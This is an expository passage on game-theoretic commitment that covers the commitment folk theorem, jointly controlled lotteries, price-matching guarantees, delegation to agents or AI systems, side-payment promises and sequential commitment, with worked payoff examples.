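Row cannot improve the odds by choosing *r* in some other way. If Row submits 0.7, Row wins when Column's number lies between 0.3 and 0.8. If Row submits 0.2, Row wins when Column's number is below 0.3 or at least 0.8. Both sets have a total length of one half, so Row expects 5 either way. The same holds for every number Row could submit. If the numbers from 0 to 1 are placed on a circle, adding Row's number rotates the circle, and Column's number, which was equally likely to be anywhere on it, remains so after the rotation.

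Row could also name a different target or enter ⊥. Column's device then selects fighting, so Row gets 2 by fighting and 0 by relinquishing, both less than 5. Changing only the fall-back action makes no difference while the targets match. Column faces the same choices, so neither player can gain by switching devices.

### The general proof

The same reasoning works for any individually rational correlated strategy γ. Both players name γ as their target and choose their numbers uniformly at random. Each also draws a fall-back action from a minmax strategy, a mixed strategy that holds the opponent to the minmax payoff.

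A player *i* who keeps to the target expects uᵢ(γ), whatever number that player submits. If player *i* abandons the target, the opponent plays the minmax strategy, so player *i* expects at most the minmax payoff. Since γ is individually rational, uᵢ(γ) is at least that large, so no deviation raises player *i*'s expected payoff. The equilibrium reproduces γ itself as well as its payoffs.

In the game with fighting options, each player chooses one of the two styles as a fall-back by tossing a coin. The copier's device contains the result of the toss, but no device available to the trend setter can use it. A trend setter who deviates must therefore choose a fall-back action without knowing how the copier's coin landed, and gets 2 at best, which is enough to support even (2, 8).

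Kalai and colleagues say they left out devices that react to such choices to keep the proof simple. One could also keep those devices and deter their use, for example by letting players choose devices that punish any opposing device that conditions on the punishment. A similar construction works with more players if the punishers can coordinate. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (Forges, 2013) proves a counterpart for games with private information, also with one universal commitment game.

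### Jointly controlled lotteries

The two numbers in the proof form a jointly controlled lottery, a random draw whose odds neither player can change alone. Solan, Solan and Solan (2018), in *Jointly Controlled Lotteries with Biased Coins*, describe a simple version with two sources that each produce a 0 or a 1. The result is 0 if the two digits agree and 1 if they differ. If one source is fair and independent of the other, the result is fair even if an adversary controls the other.

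Kalai and colleagues apply this to a couple who must decide who gets custody of a child. Each parent may insist or yield. If exactly one insists, that parent gets custody and a payoff of 3, and the other gets a payoff of 2. If both insist or both yield, neither gets custody and both get 0. Instead of asking a mediator to toss a coin, the parents can each submit the number 1 or 2 in a sealed envelope. If the numbers match, the first parent insists and the second yields. If they differ, the second insists and the first yields. A parent who picks 1 or 2 with equal probability has an expected payoff of 2.5, whatever the other parent submits.

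The envelopes have to stay sealed until both parents have submitted theirs, because a parent who saw the other's number first could choose the result. Blum (1981), in *Coin Flipping by Telephone*, solved this problem for another divorced couple, who live in different cities and want to decide who gets the car. In Blum's basic scheme, Alice picks a whole number and sends Bob a scrambled version that doesn't let him tell whether the number is odd or even. Bob guesses which it is, and the coin toss is settled by whether he is right. Alice then reveals the number, and Bob scrambles it himself to check that she hasn't changed it.

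Blum's full protocol relies on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a 160-digit number. Kalai and colleagues suggest using a similar difficulty in place of the envelopes. Each player openly submits a large number that is the product of either two or three primes. No one else can feasibly find out which, but the player who constructed it can prove it later by revealing the factors. The result then depends on whether the two players used the same number of primes.

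These lotteries are fair only if at least one source is fair. If Column's digit is 0 60% of the time, Row can get either result with 60% probability by choosing the right digit. Solan and colleagues show how to correct for such a bias when its size is known. Their procedure tosses two biased coins repeatedly and keeps a running total. The change in each round depends on both coins and averages zero as long as one of them behaves as expected. After many rounds, the total approximately follows a bell curve, which one can divide into intervals with any desired probabilities. An adversary who controls one coin can then shift the odds only slightly, and more rounds can make this shift arbitrarily small.

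The equilibrium gives players only a weak reason to randomize properly. Against an opponent who chooses uniformly, every number is equally good, so a player loses nothing by always submitting 0.7. But an opponent who expects this can submit 0.9 and win every time. Mixed equilibria often have this feature, but here it affects (5, 5), which the players can reach only through a lottery.

### The converse

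No voluntary device space can support payoffs beyond those in the theorem. Every pair of devices leads to a cell of the base game, so equilibrium payoffs are feasible. They are also individually rational, because a player can decline to commit and secure at least the minmax payoff.

As in matching pennies, this guarantee depends on private play. In the game with fighting options, an uncommitted trend setter can choose a style by tossing a coin and expect a payoff of at least 2. In Bastianello and Ismail's model, the copier's rule can respond to the action itself, so the trend setter can guarantee only 1. It is then a possible equilibrium outcome for both players to use style A, with payoffs of (1, 3).

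### Unequal and inefficient equilibria

The theorem covers outcomes that few people would call cooperative. To support (2, 8) in fight-or-relinquish, the players name a target that gives the prize to Row with probability 0.2 and to Column with probability 0.8. Row expects 2, the same as if both had fought, and Column gets the whole benefit of avoiding the fight. Row cannot gain by deviating, because Column's device would then fight, leaving Row with at most 2.

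Inefficient outcomes are possible too. For example, the players can support (3, 3) with a target under which both fight with probability ⅔ and each wins the prize outright with probability ⅙. They can also ignore the devices. Every Nash equilibrium of the base game remains an equilibrium in a voluntary device space, because an uncommitted opponent acts the same way whatever device a player picks. In fight-or-relinquish, both may therefore fight without committing, for payoffs of (2, 2).

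The title of the 2007 version, *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, is therefore too strong. Commitments make efficient outcomes possible in equilibrium, but the theorem gives no reason to expect one. Settling on a target is a bargaining problem, and both players must name exactly the same one, because even a tiny discrepancy sends them to their fall-back actions.

### Finite versions

The universal space contains infinitely many devices because targets and numbers can vary continuously. Kalai and colleagues also construct a finite space for every whole number *n*. In this space, target probabilities must be multiples of 1/*n*, and players choose their numbers from 1/*n*, 2/*n*, …, 1. The finite space supports every individually rational correlated strategy with such probabilities, and the proof is nearly the same as before.

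With *n* = 2, the available numbers are ½ and 1. Their sum is a whole number if the players choose the same one and ends in a half if they don't, so the lottery works just like the sealed envelopes. This is enough to support (5, 5). Supporting (2, 8) requires probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, which are available with *n* = 5.

The number of devices grows quickly with *n*. If each player has two actions and *n* = 10, there are 286 possible targets, or 287 with ⊥. A device combines one of these with one of ten numbers and one of two fall-back actions, so each player has 287 × 10 × 2 = 5,740 devices. Working out what two given devices will do is still easy, because the time it takes grows only polynomially with the number of digits in *n*.

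No finite space of this kind supports every outcome in fight-or-relinquish, because some outcomes require probabilities that aren't multiples of 1/*n*. No other finite voluntary space would support them all either. For games with rational payoffs, Kalai and colleagues sketch a proof that a finite voluntary space can support everything the theorem covers if and only if the feasible, individually rational payoffs form a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes.

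The edge from (2, 8) to (8, 2) shows why a sloping edge rules this out. The payoffs on this edge add up to 10. Only two cells of the table have that total, and the others have less, so an equilibrium on the edge can involve only those two cells. Among the devices that the players might use in such an equilibrium, one player's gain is always the other's loss. Games of pure conflict like this have only one equilibrium payoff, so each combination of devices that the players might use gives at most one point on the edge. A finite device space contains only finitely many such combinations, so its equilibria can reach only finitely many of the edge's infinitely many points.

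The argument doesn't apply to an edge parallel to an axis, because one player gets the same payoff everywhere along it. Suppose two people can each press a button that gives the other a dollar at no cost to themselves. Their feasible, individually rational payoffs form a square with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Neither person's payoff depends on whether they press their own button, so every pair of pressing probabilities is an equilibrium, and the equilibrium payoffs cover the whole square without commitments. Few games of interest have this form. The payoff region of the cap game has sloping edges, so an exact result requires infinitely many devices.

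### Comparison with correlated equilibrium

Game theorists had a way to coordinate players' random choices before the commitment folk theorem. Aumann's *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987) considers a chance device that draws a combination of actions, with each player receiving their own part as a suggestion. Players may ignore the suggestions, but if no player can gain by doing so while the others follow theirs, the result is a correlated equilibrium.

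Such suggestions can help considerably. One of Aumann's examples is the game of chicken:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Bottom** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the device picks each of the three cells other than (0, 0) with probability ⅓. If it suggests "top" to Row, Column is equally likely to have received either suggestion. Row expects (6 + 2)/2 = 4 from following the suggestion and (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5 from playing "bottom". If it suggests "bottom", Row knows that Column's suggestion was "left", and gets 7 by following the suggestion but 6 by playing "top". The same holds for Column, so both follow the suggestions, and each expects 5. No lottery over the game's Nash equilibria gives both players that much.

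Suggestions cannot help in fight-or-relinquish. If a coin toss assigns Row to relinquish and Column to fight, Row gets 0 by obeying and 2 by fighting. Since fighting is always better, the only correlated equilibrium is for both to fight, with payoffs (2, 2). Aumann makes the same point about a prisoner's dilemma in which both players would benefit from tossing a coin to decide who defects alone, but the player chosen to cooperate would defect anyway.

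Commitment devices change this in two ways. First, Row commits before knowing who will win the lottery, when it is worth 5 to Row, and the device relinquishes on Row's behalf if Row loses. Second, Row's choice affects what Column does. If a player ignores a suggestion, the opponent still follows their own, but if a player names a different target, the opponent's device switches to its fall-back action. Kalai and colleagues' lottery also needs no impartial mediator to choose a cell, although the players still need a way to make their devices binding.

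### Whether the devices are natural

Kalai and colleagues call their devices "mathematical constructs" that may not be natural in real applications. They aimed to establish what commitments could achieve in principle. They leave the question of which devices are natural to future work, which they think may involve psychology and other fields.

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* argues that conditional commitments of this kind require agents to reveal their commitment strategies, which may be impractical, and that agents may implement their commitments in incompatible ways. The universal space requires less disclosure than this suggests, because a trusted computer could check whether two targets match, add the numbers and carry out the resulting actions without showing either player the other's device. Incompatibility is harder to avoid, since both players must use the same ordering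 of the cells and the same format for targets.

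## Contracts, delegates and price guarantees

Some familiar institutions work similarly to the universal device space. Kalai and colleagues describe a real estate office with a large stock of contracts. A buyer and a seller may each sign any of them, but a sale takes place only if both sign the same one. Each party's promise therefore depends on the other's, just as a device in the universal space checks whether the opponent's device has the same target.

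Any contract that benefits both parties is an equilibrium, because a party who signs a different one loses the sale. Two parties who never spoke would be unlikely to pick the same contract, but Kalai and colleagues think that even non-binding talk makes agreement fairly likely. But talk alone doesn't ensure that they pick a good contract. Ehud Kalai had worked on this problem decades earlier by asking what happens when people get several chances to agree.

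### Negotiating before the game

Kalai (1981), in *Preplay negotiations and the prisoner's dilemma*, added a negotiation stage to a prisoner's dilemma that the players play only once. *Resolution of the N-Person Prisoners' Dilemma by Kalai's Preplay Negotiation Procedure* extends his results to larger groups. The negotiation starts from some initial combination of actions and lasts for one or more rounds. With at least one round, there is a perfect equilibrium in which everyone cooperates. With at least two, there is one whatever the initial actions were. (A perfect equilibrium is one that survives a small probability of mistakes, so nobody in it relies on a weakly dominated strategy.)

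A simpler procedure shows why it matters to exclude weakly dominated strategies. In *The Approval Mechanism Experiment* (Saijo, Okano and Yamakawa, 2016), two players choose actions in a prisoner's dilemma, see each other's choice, and then approve or reject it. If both approve, the choices stand; otherwise, both players get the payoff from mutual defection. In the cap game, someone would have to hold the caps until both players had approved.

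Suppose Row has cooperated and Column has defected. Row gets 0 if both approve and 1 if Row rejects, so Row rejects. After mutual cooperation, both approve. Players who foresee this face the following game when they choose their actions:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Row defects** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Cooperation is now weakly dominant. Mutual defection is still a Nash equilibrium, but only because a player who expects the other to defect is indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

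In the laboratory, people almost always cooperated under this rule. Saijo and colleagues observed 93.2% cooperation over 19 rounds, compared with 7.9% in the same game without the approval stage. No two subjects met more than once, so they could not build reputations with each other. In a single-round version, all twenty subjects cooperated and then approved, while only two of twenty cooperated without the approval stage. This is strong evidence that people can find the good equilibrium when only one agreement is worth making, but we can infer little from it about cases in which they would disagree about the terms.

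A further chance to revise can remove the bad equilibrium. *Second Thoughts of Social Dilemma in Mechanism Design* (Saijo 2019) describes a procedure whose two-player version lets a player who has defected against a cooperator switch to cooperation. If the defector declines, the cooperator may switch to defection. In the cap game, the defector gets 2 by switching and 1 by declining, so the defector switches. Anyone who cooperates at the start therefore ends up with 2, whatever the other player does first. Mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium, because either player could gain by cooperating.

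### Repeated chances to sign

In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is the obvious agreement. In *Unanimity Games and Pareto Optimality*, Kalai and Samet (1985) consider the more general problem of a group choosing from any finite list of contracts. All members name a contract at the same time. If they all name the same one, it binds them and the game ends. Otherwise they try again, up to a limit that everyone knows in advance. If every attempt fails, the status quo remains. Each contract can be a correlated strategy for some base game, in which case the status quo is to play that game without a contract.

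With a single attempt, the group can easily get stuck on a poor contract. Suppose the list for the cap game contains three items:

- the status quo, worth 1 to each player;
- a coin toss for both caps, worth 1.5 to each;
- mutual cooperation, worth 2 to each.

If both players expect the coin toss, neither can gain by naming something else.

Now suppose they have two attempts and expect to sign the coin toss at the second. A player then risks nothing by naming mutual cooperation at the first. If the other player names it too, both get 2, and if not, they fail to agree and get 1.5 from the coin toss later. Naming the coin toss at the first attempt yields 1.5 in either case, so mutual cooperation is the better proposal if there is any chance that the other player will name it.

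Kalai and Samet's proof applies this reasoning backwards from the last attempt. At each earlier attempt, the players agree on a contract they all prefer to the one they would otherwise sign next, until no such contract is left. Because the list is finite, the players need no more attempts than there are contracts. The outcome is better for everyone than the status quo, and no contract on the list would improve on it for every player.

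The theorem requires the equilibrium to be persistent and symmetric, since other Nash equilibria, even perfect ones, can leave the players with the status quo. Roughly, an equilibrium is persistent if it belongs to a smallest possible set of strategies in which each player has a best response whenever the players' behaviour is close to the set. It is symmetric if the players' behaviour after a failed attempt depends only on how many attempts have failed, not on who proposed what.

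An example in *Two-player preplay negotiation games with conditional offers* (2013) shows why a condition of this second kind is needed. Two players, A and B, take turns offering each other payments that would change the game. The best cell of the table is worth 7 in total, so they could have 3.5 each, but in one equilibrium they settle for a cell worth 3 each. If A proposes anything else, B will insist on 5 of the 7 from then on, and if B turns down the 3, A will insist on 5. A player who deviates would get only 2, so both accept 3. The problem goes away if each player has a fixed minimum that they will accept throughout the negotiation.

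Even then, repeated attempts remove waste but do not settle how the players divide the gains. The list could also include a contract under which both players cooperate with probability ¾ and Row defects alone with probability ¼. This contract is worth 2.25 to Row and 1.5 to Column. If the players expect to end up with it, Row has no reason to name mutual cooperation earlier. Kalai and Samet prove that every contract can be the outcome of a symmetric, persistent equilibrium if everyone prefers it to the status quo and no other contract is better for everyone.

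Delay does not reduce payoffs in their model. When it does, the division can become determinate. In the game with payments, if every round of delay multiplies payoffs by δ and each player has a fixed minimum, the first proposer gets a share of 1/(1 + δ). With δ = 0.9 that is about 53%, so the players divide the 7 into roughly 3.7 and 3.3. The outcome is efficient and nearly equal, but this result relies on both players being equally impatient.

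### Hiring someone else to play

Players can also commit themselves by hiring an agent, such as a lawyer or a sports agent. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai studied this in *Observable Contracts* (1991), where each player hires an agent under a contract that everyone can see. As Kalai and colleagues state the result, if a pair of pure strategies Pareto dominates a pure Nash equilibrium of the base game, its payoffs can arise in a Nash equilibrium of the game with delegation. One pair Pareto dominates another if it is better for at least one player and worse for neither.

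Let *e* be the pure equilibrium and *s* the better pair of actions. As a commitment device, each player gives an agent the instruction "play my part in *s* if the other agent has the matching instruction; otherwise play my part in *e*." If player *i* gives any other instruction, the other agent plays its part in *e*. Because *e* is an equilibrium, player *i* can then get at most uᵢ(*e*), which is no more than uᵢ(*s*). So neither player can gain by changing the instruction.

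This argument avoids both obstacles that the commitment folk theorem had to overcome, because the target is a single cell of the table and the punishment is a definite action. But these restrictions leave out most of what the later theorem covers:

| Base game | Pure equilibrium payoffs | What the delegation theorem adds |
|---|---|---|
| Cap game | (1, 1) | (2, 2) |
| Fight-or-relinquish | (2, 2) | nothing, because no cell improves on (2, 2) |
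| Game with fighting options | none | nothing, because there is no equilibrium to improve on |
| Chicken | (2, 7) and (7, 2) | nothing, because (6, 6) is worse for one player than either equilibrium |

Chicken is the most surprising case, because (6, 6) is a single cell and gives both players far more than their minmax payoff of 2. The difficulty is the punishment. Column gets 7 in one equilibrium and Row gets 7 in the other, so the threat of returning to either one would not deter the player it favors.

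Under the commitment folk theorem, the players can sustain (6, 6) because each can threaten to hold the other to 2. Row's punishment is to play "bottom" and Column's is to play "right". If both carried out their threats at once, they would get 0 each, so the two punishments do not form an equilibrium of the base game, but they don't need to, because a player who deviates alone faces only the other's punishment.

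### Matching a competitor's price

Shops make conditional commitments when they promise to match any lower price. According to Kalai and colleagues, Kalai and Satterthwaite (1986) and Salop (1986) showed that such promises can make charging the monopoly price a dominant strategy for every seller, so price matching can end price competition even though it sounds competitive.

Suppose two shops sell the same product, which costs them nothing to supply. Each of 1,000 customers wants one unit, and the most they would pay is spread evenly between $0 and $1,000. At a price of *p* dollars, 1,000 − *p* of them buy. Customers know both prices and go to the cheaper shop, or divide equally if the prices are the same. A monopolist would maximize *p*(1,000 − *p*) by charging $500, selling 500 units and earning $250,000. If both shops charge $500, each earns $125,000.

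Without guarantees, each shop would gain by undercutting the other. At $499 it would sell 501 units and earn $249,999, almost twice as much as before. The other shop would respond in the same way. In the only equilibrium, both shops charge zero, which is what the product costs.

Now suppose shop 2 posts a price of $500 and promises to match any lower price. If shop 1 charges $499, shop 2's customers also pay $499 and have no reason to leave.

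| Price at shop 1 | Shop 1 earns if shop 2 stays at $500 | Shop 1 earns if shop 2 matches |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | $125,000 | $125,000 |
| $499 | $249,999 | $124,999.50 |
| $400 | $240,000 | $120,000 |

If both shops offer the guarantee, they both sell at the lower of the two posted prices, and each earns half of what a monopolist would earn at that price. Undercutting $500 by a dollar then loses a shop 50 cents, whereas without the guarantee it would gain almost $125,000. Posting $500 is now weakly dominant. If the other shop posts less, its price applies to both unless the first shop goes even lower, which reduces profits. If the other shop posts more, $500 is the best price for both.

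The guarantee achieves this by responding to the price itself, so it isn't a device in a voluntary device space, where a device can't respond to the action of an uncommitted opponent. If shop 2 matched only advertised prices, shop 1 could charge $499 in the store without advertising and take all the customers. To sustain the monopoly price in a voluntary space, a shop would have to threaten something like the flexible lawyer's response, charging $500 if the competitor has placed the same advertisement and selling at cost otherwise.

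The example also assumes that customers can claim the guarantee without trouble. If claiming it took even $5 worth of a customer's time, everyone would go straight to the shop that posted $499, and undercutting would be profitable again. Shops may also have other reasons to offer guarantees, such as persuading customers that their prices are already low. The model shows that price matching can keep prices high, but a shop that offers it doesn't necessarily charge too much.

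### Harm to outsiders

The monopoly price is Pareto efficient for the two shops, because they cannot both earn more. The customers' losses don't count toward this efficiency, because customers are not players in the game.

At a price of zero, all 1,000 customers get the product, which is worth $500,000 to them in total. At $500, only half of them buy, and the product is worth $125,000 more to those buyers than they pay. The guarantees therefore cost the customers $375,000 and earn the shops $250,000. The remaining $125,000 is lost because the other 500 customers go without the product, although supplying them would cost nothing.

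The same caution applies to the commitment folk theorem, where "efficient" means efficient for the players who commit. Even in the original prisoner's dilemma, the two prisoners would both be better off if they could bind themselves to stay silent, but the police would fail to solve the crime. Whether it is good for people to be able to make conditional commitments depends on whom the resulting cooperation affects.

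### AI delegates that cannot defect

In future, a person might delegate to an AI system whose restrictions others can see. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, model people's choice between a "moral" AI that always cooperates and an unconstrained AI that leaves the decision to its user. Random pairs of people play a prisoner's dilemma. They choose their AIs simultaneously, see each other's choice, and then act.

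Some people are selfish, and the rest are conditional cooperators, who get an extra benefit *b* from mutual cooperation. Nobody can see which type another person is. With the payoffs of the cap game and *b* = 2, mutual cooperation is worth 4 to a conditional cooperator, and defecting against a cooperator is worth 3. Without AI, conditional cooperators cooperate only if they believe the other person will cooperate with a probability of at least ½. If conditional cooperators make up less than half of the population, everyone defects.

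The moral AI can change this, because a conditional cooperator who sees that the other person has one will cooperate. Suppose nobody has adopted it yet and conditional cooperators are a share *x* of the population. For a conditional cooperator, adopting the moral AI has two effects:

- Against another conditional cooperator, it turns mutual defection into mutual cooperation, for a gain of 4 − 1 = 3.
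- Against a selfish person, it turns mutual defection into exploitation, for a loss of 1 − 0 = 1.

The expected gain is 3*x* − (1 − *x*) = 4*x* − 1, which is positive if *x* is more than ¼. The moral AI therefore makes some cooperation possible when conditional cooperators are between a quarter and a half of the population, although selfish people never adopt it.

But the selfish people benefit most. If *x* is 0.4, half of the conditional cooperators, or 20% of the population, adopt the moral AI in equilibrium. Leaving aside the additional benefit *b*, these adopters earn 0.8 on average, because they get 2 from the 40% of people who cooperate with them and nothing from the rest. Conditional cooperators with an unconstrained AI earn 1.2. Selfish people earn 1.4, because they get 3 whenever they meet an adopter.

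Ao and Wu assume that the type with the higher material payoff gradually becomes more common. The share of conditional cooperators then falls from 40% to 25%, at which point nobody wants the moral AI any more. Without the AI, everyone would have defected from the start, both types would have earned 1, and the share would have stayed at 40%.

This long-run prediction is theoretical and depends on people's preferences following material success. Within the model, small imperfections don't overturn it. If people see each other's AI only 80% of the time, adoption stops when *x* falls to about 0.31 instead of 0.25, because an unseen commitment brings no benefit. If users can bypass the restriction 10% of the time, adoption continues until *x* is about 0.24, because users keep most of the benefit of being trusted and can sometimes defect.

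Adopters of the moral AI can be exploited because it cooperates with everyone. A flexible lawyer would cooperate only with another flexible lawyer. Ao and Wu come close to this in a variant where people may refuse to interact after seeing the other person's AI. In one equilibrium, everyone adopts the moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who hasn't. Even selfish people adopt it, because otherwise no one would deal with them. Both types earn 2, and conditional cooperators no longer decline. Selfish people do better in other equilibria, so a right to refuse makes this outcome possible but doesn't guarantee it.

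## Commitments without conditions

Many commitments people can make on their own, such as a firm limiting its capacity, are as unconditional as Ao and Wu's moral AI. In the prisoner's dilemma, giving up options in this way achieves nothing, but promises of payment or a well-chosen order of commitments can sometimes have the same effect as a condition.

### Ruling out one's own actions

In *Commitment games*, Renou (2009) studies a two-stage procedure. The players first choose, simultaneously, which of their strategies, if any, to give up for good. They then play the remaining game, knowing what the others have given up. The usual solution for games in stages is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium from every point onwards. This excludes threats that a player would not want to carry out.

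In the cap game, a player who wants to encourage cooperation can only give up defection, which amounts to an unconditional promise to cooperate. As before, this promise lowers that player's payoff by 1 and doesn't change what the other player does, so both players keep their options and defect.

A partial restriction, such as a promise to defect with at most 30% probability, fails for the same reason, because a player would defect as often as the promise allowed. Adding more rounds of commitment doesn't help either. Nobody would give up defection in the last round, so giving it up earlier couldn't prompt the other player to follow.

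Row can still respond to Column's restrictions in the second stage, but only by doing what Row wants to do at that point. The flexible lawyer, however, cooperates with another flexible lawyer even though its client would then prefer to defect.

Giving up strategies can achieve more if the players repeat the dilemma a known number of times. *Unilateral commitment in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1998) shows that both players can then cooperate in every round in equilibrium, provided there are enough rounds. These commitments are not really unconditional, though, because strategies for a repeated game specify how to respond to the opponent's earlier moves, and giving some up restricts how a player will react.

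Restrictions can also help a little when players choose a number from a range, such as a price or a tax rate. *Bilateral Commitment* (Bade, Haeringer and Renou, 2006) considers two such players, who may each narrow their own range before choosing. Suppose two shops sell slightly different products that cost them nothing to supply. A shop that charges *p* while its competitor charges *p*′ sells 12 − 2*p* + *p*′ units. Without commitments, both charge $4 and earn $32. Each would earn $36 if both charged $6, but a shop whose competitor charges $6 does best by charging $4.50, which earns it $40.50.

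Suppose shop 1 commits to a price of $4.29 and shop 2 stays free. Shop 2's best response is $4.07. Shop 1 earns about $32.14 and shop 2 about $33.15, so both gain from the commitment. But both still earn far less than $36, and the results of Bade and colleagues imply that no other restrictions would make both shops better off than this.

The obstacle is that at least one player must end up playing a best response to the other's action. If neither did, each would be at the limit of their own restriction. Either player could then have chosen a restriction slightly closer to their best response without changing the other player's action, because the other player's limit would still bind.

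This usually makes the outcome inefficient. Shop 2 is at its best response, so raising its price slightly would barely reduce its profit and would help shop 1, which could raise its own price in return. If both charged 10 cents more, they would earn about $32.45 and $33.55. Bade and colleagues prove that the outcome is inefficient in almost all games with smooth payoffs, except where it lies at the edge of the original range.

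Bade and colleagues show that any number of rounds of commitment leads to exactly the same outcomes as one round, so a series of small commitments, an idea that goes back to Schelling, does not help in their model. They contrast this with a model by Lockwood and Thomas in which gradual steps do help. In that model, players earn payoffs along the way and can never reduce their level of cooperation, whereas in Bade and colleagues' model only the final actions count.

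### Promising to pay

Players can also change each other's incentives with money. In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, Jackson and Wilkie (2005) let players simultaneously make binding promises to pay each other, depending on the actions they later take. These promises are conditional on actions, but not on what the other player has promised.

Suppose that owning both caps is worth 3.5 instead of 3, and that players can pay each other in the same units. Each could promise to pay the other 1.5 for cooperating. Cooperation would then be weakly dominant, because it yields 2 against a cooperator, the same as defection, and 1.5 against a defector, where defection yields only 1.

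However, these promises are not an equilibrium. If Column promises 1.5, Row can do better by promising to pay Column 1.1 for every cap that either player gives away, including Row's own. The payoffs become:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 1.3, 2.7 | 0.4, 3.1 |
| **Row defects** | 2.4, 1.1 | 1, 1 |

Row will now defect whatever Column does, because Row's promise cancels most of the reward that Column offered for cooperating. Column knows this and still cooperates, because doing so gives Column a payoff of 1.1 instead of 1. Row gets 2.4, more than the 2 from mutual cooperation.

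Jackson and Wilkie turn this into a general test. A player's "solo payoff" is the most that player could secure if nobody else could make promises. With two players, each can cancel the other's promises by promising the same amounts back, and can then add promises of their own, so neither will accept less than their solo payoff. In the altered cap game, the solo payoff is 2.5 each (3.5 minus a payment of just over 1), or 5 in total, but the payoffs in each cell of the table add up to at most 4. So there is no equilibrium in which the players make definite promises and take definite actions.

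With the original value of 3, the same manipulation yields only 3 − 1 = 2, so mutual cooperation passes the test, and it is the only outcome that does unless players randomize. The players can support it by each promising to pay the other 1 if they defect alone. Side payments therefore rule out mutual defection in this prisoner's dilemma but fail to support cooperation in another that differs only slightly.

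They can even destroy a good equilibrium. In one of Jackson and Wilkie's examples, two players have three actions each and get nothing unless their actions match. The three matching pairs give payoffs of (2, 2), (3, 0) and (0, 3). The outcome (2, 2) is an equilibrium without payments, but it does not survive when players can promise them, because each player can then use promises to secure almost 3.

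The results are more favourable with three or more players, because one player can no longer cheaply cancel another's promise. Suppose player 1 promises to pay 100 to each of two others if player 1 takes a certain action. To cancel this promise, player 2 would have to offer player 1 the full 200 while receiving only 100. Every pure equilibrium of the base game then survives, and so does every combination of actions that is at least as good for everyone as some pure equilibrium. Two players can get the same benefit by bringing in an outsider to hold a deposit.

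Changing how two players make their promises can help too. According to *Alternate contracts for side payments*, more efficient equilibria survive in a certain sense if the players take turns to make offers. Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, instead let players make small pledges over many rounds. A cap limits how much each player can add per round, and the pledging continues only as long as everyone agrees. Pledges already made remain binding when it stops. One of their examples is this game:

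| | Column: A | Column: B |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: A** | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |
| **Row: B** | −2, −2 | 10, −3 |

Column always prefers A, so both play A and get 0. If both played B, their payoffs would total 7. In a single round of promises, Row would offer to pay Column only 1, the least that makes B an acceptable response to Row's B. Column would then get −2, which is less than the 0 it gets without promises.

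With a cap of 1 per round, Row can pledge 1 to Column for the outcome (B, B) in six successive rounds. The payoffs at (B, B) go from (10, −3) to (9, −2), (8, −1) and so on to (4, 3). Both players then stop pledging and play B. If Row pledges less than expected in any round, Column ends the pledging and both play A. Row might like to stop after four pledges, when (B, B) is worth 6 to Row and 1 to Column, but both would then play A and Row would get 0.

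This threat works because it remains an equilibrium throughout for both to play A, and the cap stops Row from changing that in one round. With a cap of 3, Row could promise to pay 3 whenever Row plays A, and 1.1 if both play B. Row would then be sure to play B, and Column's best response would also be B, for a payoff of −1.9.

Geffner and colleagues generalize the example to finite games with any number of players. They start from an equilibrium that persists when payoffs change slightly. If the cap is small enough, the players can reach the highest total payoff and divide it in any way that gives everyone more than that equilibrium does. But the players may also stop pledging immediately. In the example, it is still an equilibrium for them to end the first round without a pledge and play A.

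### Supporting a good outcome and guaranteeing one

A procedure supports an outcome if at least one equilibrium leads to it, and guarantees the outcome if every equilibrium does. The commitment folk theorem is about support, since mutual defection remains an equilibrium of the cap game in every voluntary device space. Guaranteeing an outcome requires a different kind of procedure, such as one that lets players see some commitments before they make others.

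Arieli, Babichenko and Tennenholtz (2017), in *Sequential commitment games*, look for such a guarantee in games where players move in turn and see all earlier moves. A mediator knows the order in which players move but not their preferences. Before play begins, the mediator goes through the decision points and asks the player who moves at each one whether they want to commit to an action. Commitments are voluntary, public and irrevocable.

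Suppose Row moves first in the cap game. The mediator asks Column what to do if Row cooperates, then what to do if Row defects, and finally asks Row whether to cooperate or defect. If Column commits to cooperate after cooperation and to defect after defection, Row gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so Row cooperates. If Column doesn't commit to reward cooperation, Row will expect Column to defect and will defect too, which leaves Column with 1. Column therefore makes the commitment, and mutual cooperation is the only subgame-perfect outcome.

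Arieli and colleagues call these commitments unconditional because each fixes a single action at a single point. But Column's action after cooperation is in effect a response to what Row does, so the commitments together amount to a rule like tit-for-tat.

If the players had to commit simultaneously, mutual defection would be an equilibrium again. The wrong order can also fail, as another of their examples shows. Row chooses left or right, and Column then chooses between two outcomes:

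| | Column's first option | Column's second option |
|---|---|---|
| **After left** | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |
| **After right** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the mediator asks Row first, Row will commit to going right. If Row didn't, Column could commit to the first option in both cases, and Row would have to go left and accept a payoff of 1. Column then chooses (2, 2), although (3, 3) would be better for both.

The order that works is to ask about each point only after asking about everything that could follow it, and to finish one branch of the game before starting another. Arieli and colleagues prove that this leads to a unique, efficient outcome in every two-player game of this type, as long as neither player is indifferent between any two outcomes. The outcome need not be fair. In the example, it is (1, 4), because Column now commits first.

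It also depends on having only two players. Arieli and colleagues construct a four-player game in which every order produces an inefficient outcome for some payoffs. They leave the three-player case open.

Dutta and Ishii (2013), in *Coordinating by Not Committing*, obtain a guarantee for some games in which two players move simultaneously. In the stag hunt, two hunters each decide whether to pursue a stag, which takes both of them, or a hare:

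| | Column: stag | Column: hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Row: hare** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

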